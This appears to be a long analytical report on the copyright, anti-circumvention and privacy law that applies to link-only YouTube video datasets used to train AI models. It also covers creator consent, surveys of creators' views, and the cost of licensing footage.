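Three novelists say that Nvidia trained language models on The Pile, a collection of text that included about 196,640 books from a pirate library. They also say that Nvidia's toolkit for building models, NeMo Megatron, came with scripts that download The Pile and prepare it for training. NVIDIA (2026) answered that this was an optional setting that users would have to modify the script to turn on, and that the novelists hadn't alleged that Nvidia promoted the toolkit as a way to download copyrighted works.

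On 5 May 2026, Judge Jon Tigar let the authors suing Nvidia continue with their contributory claim. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation*, he looked at the scripts rather than the whole toolkit and accepted that, as alleged, they had no purpose except to speed up infringement. He also found that the authors had adequately alleged encouragement, because Nvidia had written and distributed the code and encouragement doesn't require advertising. Frankfurt Kurnit stresses that the authors haven't proved any of this yet. In November they amended their complaint to add that Nvidia had passed pirated books on to others, including Adobe, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Seeded Pirated Books and Shared Them With Adobe, Authors Allege* (2026).

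Snap's position resembles Nvidia's in that Snap used the collection itself and then gave other people a program for obtaining it. If a judge looked only at that program, the many lawful uses of yt-dlp or Python would not help Snap. But the material differs, because creators themselves put most of Panda-70M's videos online, whereas the books in The Pile came from pirates. Some of the videos are under Creative Commons licences, and some people who run the program will have a good fair use defence or will be copying under the EU's research exception. It is therefore hard to say that the program has no substantial lawful use.

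The greater risk is liability for encouraging infringement. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the file-sharing case that *Cox* relies on, the Supreme Court gave instructions on how to infringe as an example of encouragement, and a dataset's download instructions tell people how to copy videos. Snap would point to its research-only notice, much as Cox pointed to its warnings to subscribers. The notice would be less convincing if Snap had done nothing when companies ignored it.

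The publisher of the links can be liable for contributing to infringement only if a user of the list infringed. If a court holds that training on downloaded videos is fair use, the publisher can't be liable for contributing to that training. The creator would also have to identify somebody who used the list and copied the video in the United States.

Creators could also try vicarious liability, which *Cox* did not change. It applies to someone who can stop an infringement and profits directly from it. Judge Tigar dismissed that claim against Nvidia, with permission to try again, because the plaintiffs had shown only that Nvidia controlled its own tools, and had not shown that access to The Pile attracted customers. A university that gives away a list of links has even less control and no customers.

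### Supplying a tool that gets past YouTube's protection

Download programs raise a separate problem under Section 1201, which bans supplying certain tools as well as using them. The ban covers a tool, or part of one, if its maker designed it primarily to get past technical protection, if it has little other commercial purpose, or if somebody markets it for that use.

If a court decided that YouTube's cipher controls copying but not access, the company that downloaded the golf lesson would not be liable under Section 1201. Anyone who supplied the program could still be liable, including someone who published it as a script.

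In Reddit's suit against SerpApi and Perplexity, the judge let Reddit pursue SerpApi for supplying a tool and Perplexity for using one, according to Loeb & Loeb. Perplexity counted as a user because it set the parameters and ran the searches. By that reasoning, Snap would be the supplier of its download program, and a laboratory that ran it would be the user.

Snap could reply that its program mainly organises downloads and cuts clips. The program is adapted from video2dataset, an open-source tool that leaves the downloading to yt-dlp, which volunteers maintain. A more careful publisher could leave out the program and tell users to find their own, but linking to yt-dlp might not be much safer than bundling it. In *Universal v. Reimerdes*, a New York judge barred a website from posting a program for decrypting DVDs and from linking to other copies, and the appeals court upheld the order in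 2001. The judge limited liability for linking to people who know the program is unlawful and link to it in order to spread it. No US court appears to have held that yt-dlp is unlawful, so a researcher who links to it today would have a reasonable argument against liability.

Creators don't seem to have used the ban on tools against a dataset publisher. Ted Entertainment's case against Snap is about the videos Snap downloaded for itself.

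### Links in EU law

EU law treats some links as a "communication to the public", which needs the copyright owner's permission. Three decisions of the Court of Justice explain which links count.

In *Svensson* (2014), Swedish journalists sued Retriever Sverige, a media monitoring company, for giving its customers links to their articles, which were free to read on a newspaper's site. The EU Court of Justice held that a link needs permission only if it reaches a new public, meaning people the owner didn't have in mind when allowing the original publication. A page open to everyone is already meant for all internet users, so a dataset can link to a creator's own public upload without asking. The Court would have required permission if the link had let people past a paywall.

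*GS Media* (2016) concerned GeenStijl, a Dutch website that had linked to leaked Playboy photographs on a file-sharing site. The Court held that someone who links to an unauthorised copy infringes if they knew, or should have known, that it was unauthorised. It presumes that people who link for profit knew, unless they show otherwise.

Miech and colleagues' warning about re-uploads in HowTo100M suggests that video datasets contain links to stolen copies. A university that publishes a million links can plausibly say that it didn't know which ones were stolen. A company has to overcome the presumption that it knew, and can hardly claim to have checked each upload. It might cite a 2017 decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to apply the presumption to search engines, because nobody could expect them to check every picture they find. But the comparison may not persuade a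 judge, because a dataset is less essential to the internet than a search engine and its builders choose what goes into it.

Once a creator reports that a link leads to a stolen copy, even a university that published the link knows about it. A creator's email identifying the link's row in the dataset therefore has legal force in the EU, although it has little in the US after *Cox*.

The third case, *VG Bild-Kunst* (2021), involved a German collecting society that would license pictures to an online library only if the library blocked other sites from framing them. The Court held that a site that gets around such a block needs permission, and that owners can restrict framing only through effective technical measures. If the teacher turns off embedding on YouTube, a website that finds a way to embed the lesson anyway would need the teacher's permission, but a dataset that links to the lesson's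 YouTube page does not bypass that setting.

Unlisted videos are a harder case because YouTube leaves them out of search results and channel pages but lets anyone with the address watch. If the golf teacher sends an unlisted lesson to twelve pupils and one of them posts the address on a forum, a builder who collects addresses from archived web pages, as Hochlehnert and colleagues did, could pick it up. Under *Svensson*, the teacher could argue that the dataset's users are a new public, since the lesson was only for the pupils. The builder could answer from *VG Bild-Kunst* that the teacher should have used a real barrier, such as making the video private. The builder's answer seems stronger, though *VG Bild-Kunst* was about framing and the Court hasn't ruled on unlisted videos.

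These decisions cover only the link, and the download needs its own exception. A download program also raises the issue of the EU's ban on supplying tools that bypass technical protection. The regional court in Hamburg ruled against the firm hosting youtube-dl's website even though the site only linked to the program, which was on GitHub.

### What the downloader takes on

Someone who downloads videos from the links is in much the same position as someone who found the videos without a dataset. In the US, they need fair use for the copies and an answer to Section 1201. The publisher's decision to share only links doesn't protect them, as another California case shows. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026) let makers of adult films proceed with a suit accusing Meta of downloading their films through BitTorrent, a file-sharing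 system, to train AI models. Their claim depends on what Meta itself allegedly copied, regardless of how it learned of the files.

Publishing only links spares the publisher from distributing the videos, but it may increase the downloader's risk. When a team releases video files, only that team goes through YouTube's protections. Everyone else copies the files from the team, so they need a defence for copying but haven't bypassed anything on YouTube. If a hundred laboratories each follow Panda-70M's links instead, each has to fetch up to 3.8 million videos from YouTube and could face its own claim under Section 1201. At the statutory minimum of $200 per video, a laboratory that downloaded the whole list could owe $760 million.

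In Europe, a commercial company has to respect any valid reservation that exists when it makes its copy, not when the publisher made the list. If the teacher added a reservation to the lesson's description in 2024, it applies to a company that downloads the video today but not to one that downloaded it in 2023. The dataset's rows won't show the change, so the company has to check each video again. In this respect links serve creators better than files do, because someone who receives a file from 2022 may never see the page where the creator has since objected.

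### A video that its creator deletes

Suppose a university lists the golf lesson in a link-only dataset in 2022, having downloaded it to write captions. A company follows the link in June 2023, saves the video and trains a generator on it. In 2024 the teacher decides to sell lessons through a paid course and deletes the free one from YouTube. This is what happens to each part of the chain:

| Who has what | Effect of the deletion |
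|---|---|
| The public list, with link, timestamps and caption | The row stays, but the link leads nowhere |
| The university's copy | None |
| The company's copy from 2023 | None |
| The model trained on it | None |
| Someone who first uses the list in 2025 | Can't get the lesson from YouTube |

Deleting a video stops new downloads through the dataset's link, but anyone who has already downloaded it keeps their copy. If the university had released files instead of links, the laboratory could still have got the lesson in 2025, so the link-only format gave the teacher some protection. How much depends on when the companies that matter downloaded the videos. Large companies that can afford to copy a whole dataset tend to do so early, and latecomers are more likely to be students and small laboratories.

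US law doesn't require the company to delete its copy when the original video is taken down. But the teacher still owns the copyright, and deleting the video doesn't waive any claim over earlier copying. If the teacher finds the lesson on the list in December 2026, the company may argue that the three-year limit for suing ran out in June. The teacher would answer that the three years started when the teacher discovered the copying, a rule many courts accept. If the company copied the saved file again in 2025 to train a newer model, that may be a separate infringement with its own three-year limit. In *Petrella v. MGM* (2014), the Supreme Court confirmed that each new infringing act starts a new period.

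The paid course might help the teacher on fair use, since people now pay for the lesson. The company would point out that the lesson was free when the company copied it.

In Europe, the mining exception lets the company keep its copy for as long as the mining requires. Deleting the video doesn't reserve any rights. A company that got the video from someone else's hard drive in 2025 would be in a weaker position, because it couldn't say that the video was freely available online.

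Deleting the video can also destroy evidence. The list contains only an identifier, and the teacher has to show that it belonged to the lesson. Once the video is deleted, YouTube no longer shows a title for that identifier, and the teacher may also have lost the upload date. Making the video private blocks new downloads just as well and keeps the record in the teacher's account. A creator who wants the video off YouTube altogether should first save the original file, the address and the upload details.

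One court took the loss of control seriously in the *Reddit* case, where the defendants allegedly collected posts in a way that bypassed Reddit's delete button. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge counted this towards Reddit's right to sue, because people discuss subjects such as addiction and fertility more openly when they can remove what they wrote. The injury was to Reddit's own reputation, but creators could make a similar argument about videos they took down for personal reasons.

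### How many links stop working

*Link-Rot in Web-Sourced Multimedia Datasets* (Lakic, Rossetto and Bernstein, 2023) tested 24 datasets with more than 270 million links in total and found that over 20% of the content was no longer available. The datasets varied in age and included images as well as video, so the figure isn't a yearly rate for YouTube.

AudioSet gives a better idea of how fast links stop working. Google published it in 2017 as a list of ten-second YouTube clips labelled by sound, such as a dog barking. In *PANNs* (2020), Kong, Cao and colleagues report that in December 2018 they could download 1,934,187 of the training clips, or 94%. A loss of 6% in under two years is about 3.5% a year. At that rate, the list would lose about 30% of its clips in ten years, and Panda-70M would lose roughly 130,000 source videos in its first year. The real rate could easily differ, because some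 downloads fail for reasons other than removal, and golf lessons may last longer than clips of television programmes that YouTube removes after complaints.

Failed downloads are a poor measure of creators' wishes. A link can stop working because the creator deleted the video, because YouTube closed the channel, or because a record company objected to the music. YouTube may also refuse requests that it suspects are automated. Hochlehnert and colleagues got 80 million videos from about 130 million addresses, but the videos at the other 50 million or so were not necessarily deleted.

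The losses make research harder to repeat. Suppose one laboratory reports in 2022 that its model labels 80% of a dataset's test videos correctly, and another reports 82% in 2026. If a tenth of the test videos have disappeared, the two results come from different tests, and the improvement may be due to the loss of some difficult videos. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had this problem with Kinetics, a set of YouTube clips of human actions. It replenished the collection for the 2020 edition so that each of the 700 actions had at least 700 clips, but results on the new edition no longer matched results on the old one.

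Creators can also trim or blur a YouTube video without changing its address. If the golf teacher cuts thirty seconds from the start, the timestamp that marked the bunker shot now points to a later part of the video, and the caption is wrong.

Publishing the video files would solve these problems, but creators could no longer withdraw their videos from the dataset. Researchers can partly solve the problems by publishing a list of the videos they managed to download, with dates and a short digital fingerprint of each file. Another laboratory could then compare its results on the videos that both teams have. In the EU, research organisations may also keep secure copies to check results, but this doesn't give them the right to share those copies with everyone.

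### Finding out from the list

A link list is often the only way for creators to learn that someone used their videos. The search tool that *The Atlantic* published in 2025 depends on the YouTube identifiers in these lists, and Reisner could not have looked up the videos from captions alone. YouTube-8M identifies videos less directly, using Google's own codes and a separate table that connects them to YouTube identifiers. Google can remove a video from that table without reissuing the dataset, which helps creators who have deleted a video but makes the collection harder to search.

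The published lists are also useful in court. Ted Entertainment and the other plaintiffs say that hundreds of their videos are in HD-VILA-100M and Panda-70M. According to ClassAction.org's *Content Creators Claim Snap Wrongfully ‘Scrapes’ Content From YouTube to Train AI*, they want to represent everyone in the United States who uploaded an original video that Snap took from those datasets. A court could use the lists to work out who belongs to that group, whereas a company's private collection would first have to be disclosed in the litigation.

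A video's presence on a list of links doesn't prove that a particular company downloaded it. Amazon uses this defence, but Snap can't easily do so for a dataset that its own researchers built and described in a paper.

Publishing the list of video links made Snap easier to sue than a company that collected its videos in private and described its data in a sentence. A cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safest to publish nothing. That would be the worst outcome for creators, because companies could keep copying their videos and creators would have no list to search.

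## Should creators be asked, and can it be done at this scale?

Dataset builders can obey the law and still give creators good reason to complain. A university in Paris can copy the golf lesson for research even if the teacher objects, and US courts may let companies train video generators on it without permission. Whether builders should ask anyway depends largely on what they are making. A company that sells a video generator has the strongest reason to ask and can probably afford to. Researchers have better reasons not to ask, and few could pay for as many hours of video as Panda-70M contains.

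### Why ask when the law doesn't require it?

Creators often care who uses their work and for what, even when someone offers money. Miranda Webster, who makes hiking and camping videos, would happily take several thousand dollars from a guiding company that wanted to show the videos. But Webster thinks no payment for AI training would be worth the possible fallout, according to *The AI boom is turning old content into cash cows for creators* (Jones, 2025).

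Creators have never controlled every use of their work. A critic can mock the hiking videos, and a rival can film the same trail. Asking beforehand matters more for training, though, because the creator can't withdraw permission later. Webster could delete a video and stop new people from watching it, but a finished model would keep whatever it had learned.

The golf teacher also published the lesson for golfers, not for model builders. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, information shared in one setting should travel only in ways that fit that setting. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to material scraped from the web. Nissenbaum was writing about personal information, so the theory fits a family's home videos better than a lesson on bunker shots.

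Melissa Hunter, who advises family channels, started one in 2012 with a son who was then eight. The son, now an adult, opposes AI on environmental grounds. Hunter has made the videos private but fears that Google had already trained its video generator, Veo, on them, according to The Star's *Google is training AI tools on YouTube videos. Creators aren't happy* (2025). Hunter accepted YouTube's terms before anything like Veo existed.

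Anyone who publishes accepts some uses they can't foresee. Search engines index a golf lesson posted online, historians may study it in fifty years, and few people think either should ask the teacher first. But unlike a video generator trained on the lesson, a search engine leads people to it and a historian tells them something about it.

Asking matters most when the model may compete with the people whose work trained it. An animator whose clips help train a video generator could lose commissions to it. Human animators also learn from each other's videos and then compete, though, and one animator's refusal wouldn't protect anyone, because a generator trained on everyone else's clips would compete just as strongly. These are good reasons to doubt that asking would save creators' jobs, but they don't refute the claim that people whose work makes a product possible should have some say in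 it, since the company still needs animators as a group even if it can do without any one of them.

### Reasons not to ask

Dataset builders seldom explain why they didn't ask creators for consent. *MERLOT Reserve* (2022), which describes a model that learned from a large set of YouTube videos, is an exception. The team chose public channels that earned money, and some of the owners make videos full-time. They argued that uploaders tend to understand YouTube's privacy policy, and that using the videos for research was fair use. They also published only the video identifiers, so that deleting a video would also remove it from the dataset.

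These reasons are weaker than they seem. Creators who make a living from their channels lose income if they delete their videos, and deletion doesn't remove the copies researchers already have. Creators can also understand YouTube's privacy policy without expecting a university to download their videos.

One argument against requiring consent is that a model learns from a video much as a viewer does. Anyone can watch a thousand golf lessons and then start teaching golf, and the teachers have no right to stop them. A model also picks up general patterns and usually doesn't keep the lessons themselves. But a viewer adds to the teacher's view count, sees the advertisements and may book a lesson. Someone who learned from the videos can then teach a few pupils a day, while a model can serve millions of people at once. These differences don't prove that training is wrong, but they do mean that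 a rule which works for human viewers may not work for models.

Refusals could also distort research. Suppose a team asks 10,000 channels for permission to study how people teach practical skills, and hobbyists agree while professional teachers refuse. The team's model would then be trained on few examples of professional teaching. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), a paper from Sony's AI research group, notes that developers see creators' resistance to scraping as a loss of diverse, high-quality material.

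Scraped datasets are already skewed because their builders select for things like popularity, English subtitles or advertising income. A builder who asks for consent can at least count the refusals and compare the people who agreed with those who didn't. That doesn't help when the refusals depend on what is being studied. If researchers want to measure false medical claims on YouTube, the channels that make them are the least likely to agree. Asking would let those channels block research about themselves, so researchers shouldn't ask in this case.

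Requiring consent could also reduce competition. Google already claims a licence to everything on YouTube, and Jones reports that creators can't opt out of having Google train Veo 3 on their videos. If all other developers needed permission, Google would have a large advantage over its rivals and universities.

The case for asking creators applies to Google too. Hunter agreed to broad terms in 2012, which is hardly the same as being asked about a video generator. A law that required permission but counted upload terms as permission would favour the platforms, and lawmakers should take that objection seriously. But the objection is a poor excuse for a company that could ask voluntarily and chooses not to.

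### Opt-outs, payment and permission for commercial use

An opt-out is less work for builders, and EU law relies on one for commercial data mining. It works only if creators know about the dataset and builders act on their objections. Hong and colleagues point out that many people don't regard opt-outs as meaningful consent, because they must first discover that they are in a dataset and then get themselves out. The Sony paper cites studies in which developers often failed to check creators' stated preferences, ignored them or deliberately got around them. An opt-out is therefore a reasonable policy for a research group that publishes a searchable list of its videos, but it means very little when a company keeps its list secret.

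Another compromise is to give creators a share of the proceeds without letting them refuse, as India's proposal would. This would satisfy someone who wants income but not someone like Webster. Payment can also have odd effects. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) uses an economic model of a platform, such as a stock photo site, that sells the work of two creators and the output of a generator trained on that work. One creator's work is of lower quality.

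In the version without payment, creators must allow training in order to use the platform. If the weaker creator can't sell enough to cover their costs, they leave and the platform loses their training data, so it prices creators' work to keep that creator selling. In the version with payment, creators may refuse training, and those who agree share part of the generator's revenue.

In a hypothetical example, the weaker creator has costs of $100 a month and creators receive half of all revenue. Without payment for training, this creator must sell $200 of work a month to stay. If the platform pays for training and the generator earns $1,000, the two creators split $500, and the weaker one can stay without selling anything. The platform no longer needs to protect the weaker creator's sales, so it raises the price of creators' work and customers move to the generator.

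Both creators earn more in this version, but the weaker one now only supplies training data. Customers are worse off because prices are higher. The result depends on the platform needing its creators to stay, so it probably doesn't carry over to scraping. A company that downloads videos from YouTube loses nothing if the creators later give up, and refusing to pay them wouldn't protect their sales.

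The third compromise is to require permission only for commercial use, which is roughly what UK law does. This requires asking where competition and profit make it most important, and leaves researchers free to study people who would refuse. It seems the best of the three, but it is hard to keep research data out of commercial products. CommonPool, the list of image links that Hong and colleagues audited, was meant for academic research, but its licence allows commercial use. Hong and colleagues found people on its GitHub page who mentioned downloading it for a company.

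Companies can also answer creators' complaints by saying they used a dataset that someone else compiled. Tubefilter (2024) reports that after reporters found YouTube subtitles in The Pile, the text collection at issue in the novelists' suit against Nvidia, an Anthropic spokesperson said YouTube's terms cover direct use of YouTube, which is different from using The Pile. A commercial-use rule would therefore have to apply to whoever trains the product, however they got the videos.

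### The people in the video

A creator's permission doesn't cover everyone on screen. If the golf teacher films a lesson with a pupil, the pupil may not want a model to learn from their face, voice or swing. DeHart, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Proposing an Interactive Audit Pipeline for Visual Privacy Research*, warn that researchers who scrape images and videos can unintentionally collect footage of children and bystanders. They suggest that researchers may need to seek permission from everyone involved. That is reasonable for a lesson with one pupil but impossible for a video of a crowded beach, where the builder would have to blur the faces or leave the video out.

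The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives the pupil rights that copyright doesn't. The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including a recognisable face in a video. It has no general exemption for public information, whereas California's privacy law exempts much of what people have made public themselves.

A dataset builder under the GDPR needs a legal basis for using the pupil's data, and consent is one of six. A company that hasn't asked anybody would usually rely on its "legitimate interests", which means showing that it needs the data and that the pupil's interests don't outweigh its own. A public university may be able to rely on its public role instead. The builder must also have a specific purpose, collect no more than that purpose requires, inform the people concerned and respond when they ask to see or delete their data or object to its use. Hong and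 colleagues doubt that anyone can gather billions of items just in case they prove useful and still comply with the rule on collecting no more than necessary. The rules are looser for research. For example, researchers can skip individual notices that would take disproportionate effort, as long as they publish the information.

Stricter rules apply to sensitive information such as health, religion or sexual orientation. A builder can use it if the person it describes has clearly made it public. This exception applies if the golf teacher talks about having diabetes, but not if the teacher mentions that the pupil has it, because the pupil didn't disclose it.

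In May 2025 the higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court accepted Meta's claim of legitimate interests, giving weight to users' ability to object, but it ruled in urgent proceedings, which allow only a limited review. Meta could notify its users because they have accounts. A team that scrapes YouTube has no such link to the people in the videos, so it would find the same argument harder to make. A team outside the EU may not need the argument, since the GDPR applies to foreign teams only if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

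University ethics boards offer little protection to people who appear in online videos, at least in the United States. Under federal rules, a study involves human subjects if the researchers interact with people or use identifiable private information about them, and boards often decide that public web pages are not private. Hong and colleagues' board ruled that their audit of CommonPool was not human-subjects research because the data came from the web. The team still kept the images on a secure server and added false details to the examples they described, so that readers couldn't trace anyone. A researcher normally needs consent to film twenty golfers in a laboratory, but may not need a review to download twenty million clips of people.

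That audit gives the best evidence of what large scraped collections contain. In April 2025 the team downloaded 12.8 million randomly chosen images with their captions, 0.1% of CommonPool. They used software to flag possible personal information, checked the flagged items by hand and scaled some of the counts up to the full dataset. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates, and estimated that the full dataset includes at least 136,000 images of CVs belonging to people with a public online presence. In 142 samples, the text gave someone's full name and their religion, race or sexual orientation, and 139 of those images showed a face.

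CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by supplying the position of each face their detector found, so that the download program would blur it. The audit estimated that the detector missed at least 100 million real faces. Users can also turn off the blurring and use the listed positions to find the faces.

Nobody appears to have audited a YouTube dataset in this way. Such a dataset would probably contain fewer scanned passports, which people rarely post as videos, but many more voices, homes and children. Blurring faces would also be harder, because missing a face in a single frame exposes that person.

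People who find themselves in a link-only dataset may also struggle to get anyone to act. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, one of its makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because LAION wasn't hosting them. The reply was accurate about the hosting, but LAION had still put the link on a list for people who train models.

### What creators say

Most surveys show that creators want a say, though the numbers depend heavily on the question. Adobe (2025), which makes creative software, found that 69% of creators were concerned about companies training AI on their content without permission. The survey covered 16,000 people in eight countries, according to *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026), a book about AI and creative work. In the same survey, 86% said they used generative AI, which means many creators use these tools and are also concerned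 about how companies train them.

Net Influencer's *Over 90 Percent of Creators Use AI as Licensing Gaps Persist* gives a much lower figure, 37%. Respondents seem to have chosen from a list of risks, and the most common choice, at 44%, was AI content released without disclosure. Those who chose another risk may still object to training.

Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 2,000 creative professionals and independent creators in the US, the UK and Japan and grouped them by their attitudes to AI. Of the largest group, the 41% who were open to AI but undecided, 92% thought companies shouldn't train AI on artists' work without consent, as did 97% of the most sceptical group. Video professionals were less likely than illustrators to agree strongly (32% against 48%), although video professionals were the most likely to see AI as a threat to their profession.

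Adobe has a stake in these results because it promotes its own generator, Firefly, as trained on licensed material. Its respondents also include many designers and photographers, so the surveys are weaker evidence about YouTubers than their size suggests.

The UK government's consultation on copyright and AI drew 11,514 responses. Of the 10,112 that came through its online portal, 88% wanted companies to get a licence in all cases and 3% supported the government's opt-out plan, according to Woodbridge and O'Hare. Their book wrongly describes the 88% as the share of UK creators. It is the share of people who chose to respond through the portal, and campaigners respond more often than people who don't mind.

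Individual YouTubers' views are more mixed. Dave Wiskus, who runs the creator-owned streaming service Nebula, called training on The Pile's subtitles "theft" in 2024. Tubefilter (2026) reports that creators, led by the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, are lobbying for stronger protection against unlicensed scraping. But Kameron Buckner, who posts legal tips, signed up with a licensing company partly in the hope of improving how AI represents Black people. Morgan Gold, who films life on a farm, told Jones that YouTube's setting for third-party training was acceptable but offered no reason to turn it on, since it guarantees neither money nor more viewers.

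YouTube has not published how many creators have turned the setting on. A spokesperson told Jones there was "strong interest" but would not give numbers. The talent manager Reed Duchscher discussed the setting with about fifty creators and managers and found none interested. Most of the channels involved were successful, and Duchscher said people who earn over $500,000 a year no longer care about such things.

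The only figure comes from Oxylabs, which sells web-scraping services. It offers a dataset of four million videos from one million channels, and says all the owners have agreed to AI training through YouTube's setting. TechRadar's *Thousands of YouTubers are letting AI firms train models* repeats the claim. If it is accurate, the dataset has more source videos than Panda-70M. The setting covers whole channels and Oxylabs took only four videos from each on average, so the total available could be much larger. The figure doesn't show what share of creators agreed, and buyers would also have to check that each creator had allowed their company.

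### Models and datasets made with permission

At least one company has built a commercial video generator mostly from footage it licensed. Moonvalley released the generator, Marey, in July 2025. According to PetaPixel's *Moonvalley Releases Marey, an ‘Ethical’ AI Video Tool Built for Pro Filmmakers* (2025), it makes high-definition clips of up to five seconds and lets filmmakers control the camera and the movement of objects. Moonvalley says most of its training footage came directly from creators and filmmakers who wanted to license it. VentureBeat reports that the company took several months to arrange the licensing.

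Marey shows that a developer can ask for permission and still finish a product, and several months is not a long delay. It doesn't show that licensed footage produces a model as good as one trained on tens of millions of scraped clips. PetaPixel also raises the concern that some creators may have signed licences long before this kind of AI existed. A stock agency's licence can be valid even if the camera operator who signed it never imagined a video generator.

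Researchers have also collected video from people who agreed to take part. *ViSpeak* (2025), a project on models that respond to live video, recruited 610 people aged 10 to 70 and obtained a signed agreement from each. Ego4D, which Meta and a group of universities released in 2021, has about 3,670 hours of daily life that more than 900 people recorded with cameras they wore. This method deals with the participants' copyright and privacy together, because they know what the footage is for. It is also slow, and Panda-70M is about 45 times as long as Ego4D. Nor can volunteers be recruited to film erupting volcanoes or past decades such as the 1990s.

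There is a growing trade in creators' existing footage. By January 2025, OpenAI, Google, Moonvalley and others were paying hundreds of creators for unpublished videos, according to *YouTubers are selling their unused video footage to AI companies* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. Intermediaries such as Troveo collect the footage, negotiate the terms and license it in bulk. Most deals bar the buyer from making a digital double of the creator, imitating exact scenes from the channel or using the footage in ways that could damage the creator's reputation. Creators can't express conditions like these through an on/off setting.

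### What would it cost to license Panda-70M?

The Bloomberg report gives prices of $1 to $4 per minute. Most unused footage from YouTube, Instagram and TikTok creators sold for $1 to $2, while 4K and drone footage cost more. Panda-70M's clips total about 166,800 hours, or ten million minutes, so at $1 to $2 a minute they would cost $10 million to $20 million.

Other reported prices give very different totals. Peter Hollens, who posts a cappella videos, earned $33,000 in a year by licensing 1,000 hours of old videos through Troveo, or $33 per hour of footage. Reuters' older *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data* quotes a data dealer's estimate of $100 to $300 an hour for longer films. Sinima, a video platform launched in October 2026, values eligible footage at $4,000 to $7,500 an hour, of which creators keep 85%, according to gen-ai.news' *Worried About AI Training on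 Your Videos?* (2026).

| Basis | Price per hour | Cost of 166,800 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hollens's old videos | $33 | $5.5 million |
| Most unused creator footage | $60–$120 | $10–20 million |
| Top reported price for creator footage | $240 | $40 million |
| Longer films | $100–$300 | $17–50 million |
| Sinima's valuation | $4,000–$7,500 | $667 million–$1.25 billion |

Sinima's figure comes from an advertisement to creators, not from sales records, and is at least sixteen times the top price Bloomberg reported. Judging by the other rows, a large company could afford the footage. Even $40 million is far less than the $760 million in minimum damages that a company could owe under Section 1201 for unlawfully downloading all of Panda-70M's videos.

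The table leaves out a good deal, including the work of finding the owners. *The Atlantic* found just under eight videos per channel in the datasets it searched. At that rate, Panda-70M's videos would come from about 480,000 channels. If contacting each owner and recording the answer took ten minutes, the work would occupy forty people for a year. The average channel would earn between $21 and $42, and many owners wouldn't reply for that.

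Music would add more copyright owners to ask, though a team training a silent video generator could avoid most of them by deleting the sound. It would still need releases from the people on screen if it wanted their agreement too.

The buyer would also pay for footage it can't use. Wang and colleagues dropped 37% of their clips because they found text near the edges of the picture. A team that paid by the minute and then applied the same filter would spend about 60% more for each usable hour.

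The $10 million to $20 million figure is probably too low for a dataset that anyone can download, mainly because the prices are for a licence to one company. Hollens can sell the same videos to several buyers, but a creator who put videos in a public dataset would have little left to sell and would reasonably ask for much more.

A company that doesn't need these particular videos could avoid much of the searching. Hollens has 1,400 hours available, and about 120 archives of that size would match Panda-70M's length. The footage would be less varied, since 120 creators would cover far fewer places and activities than 480,000 channels. Troveo had paid creators more than $5 million by January 2025, which at $1 to $2 a minute would buy footage equal to a quarter to half of Panda-70M's length.

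Universities would have to work on a smaller scale. At the same prices, a collection as long as FineVideo, the 3,400-hour set of Creative Commons videos, would cost $204,000 to $408,000, which a large research grant could cover. A collection as long as LAION-BVD would cost $810 million to $1.6 billion.
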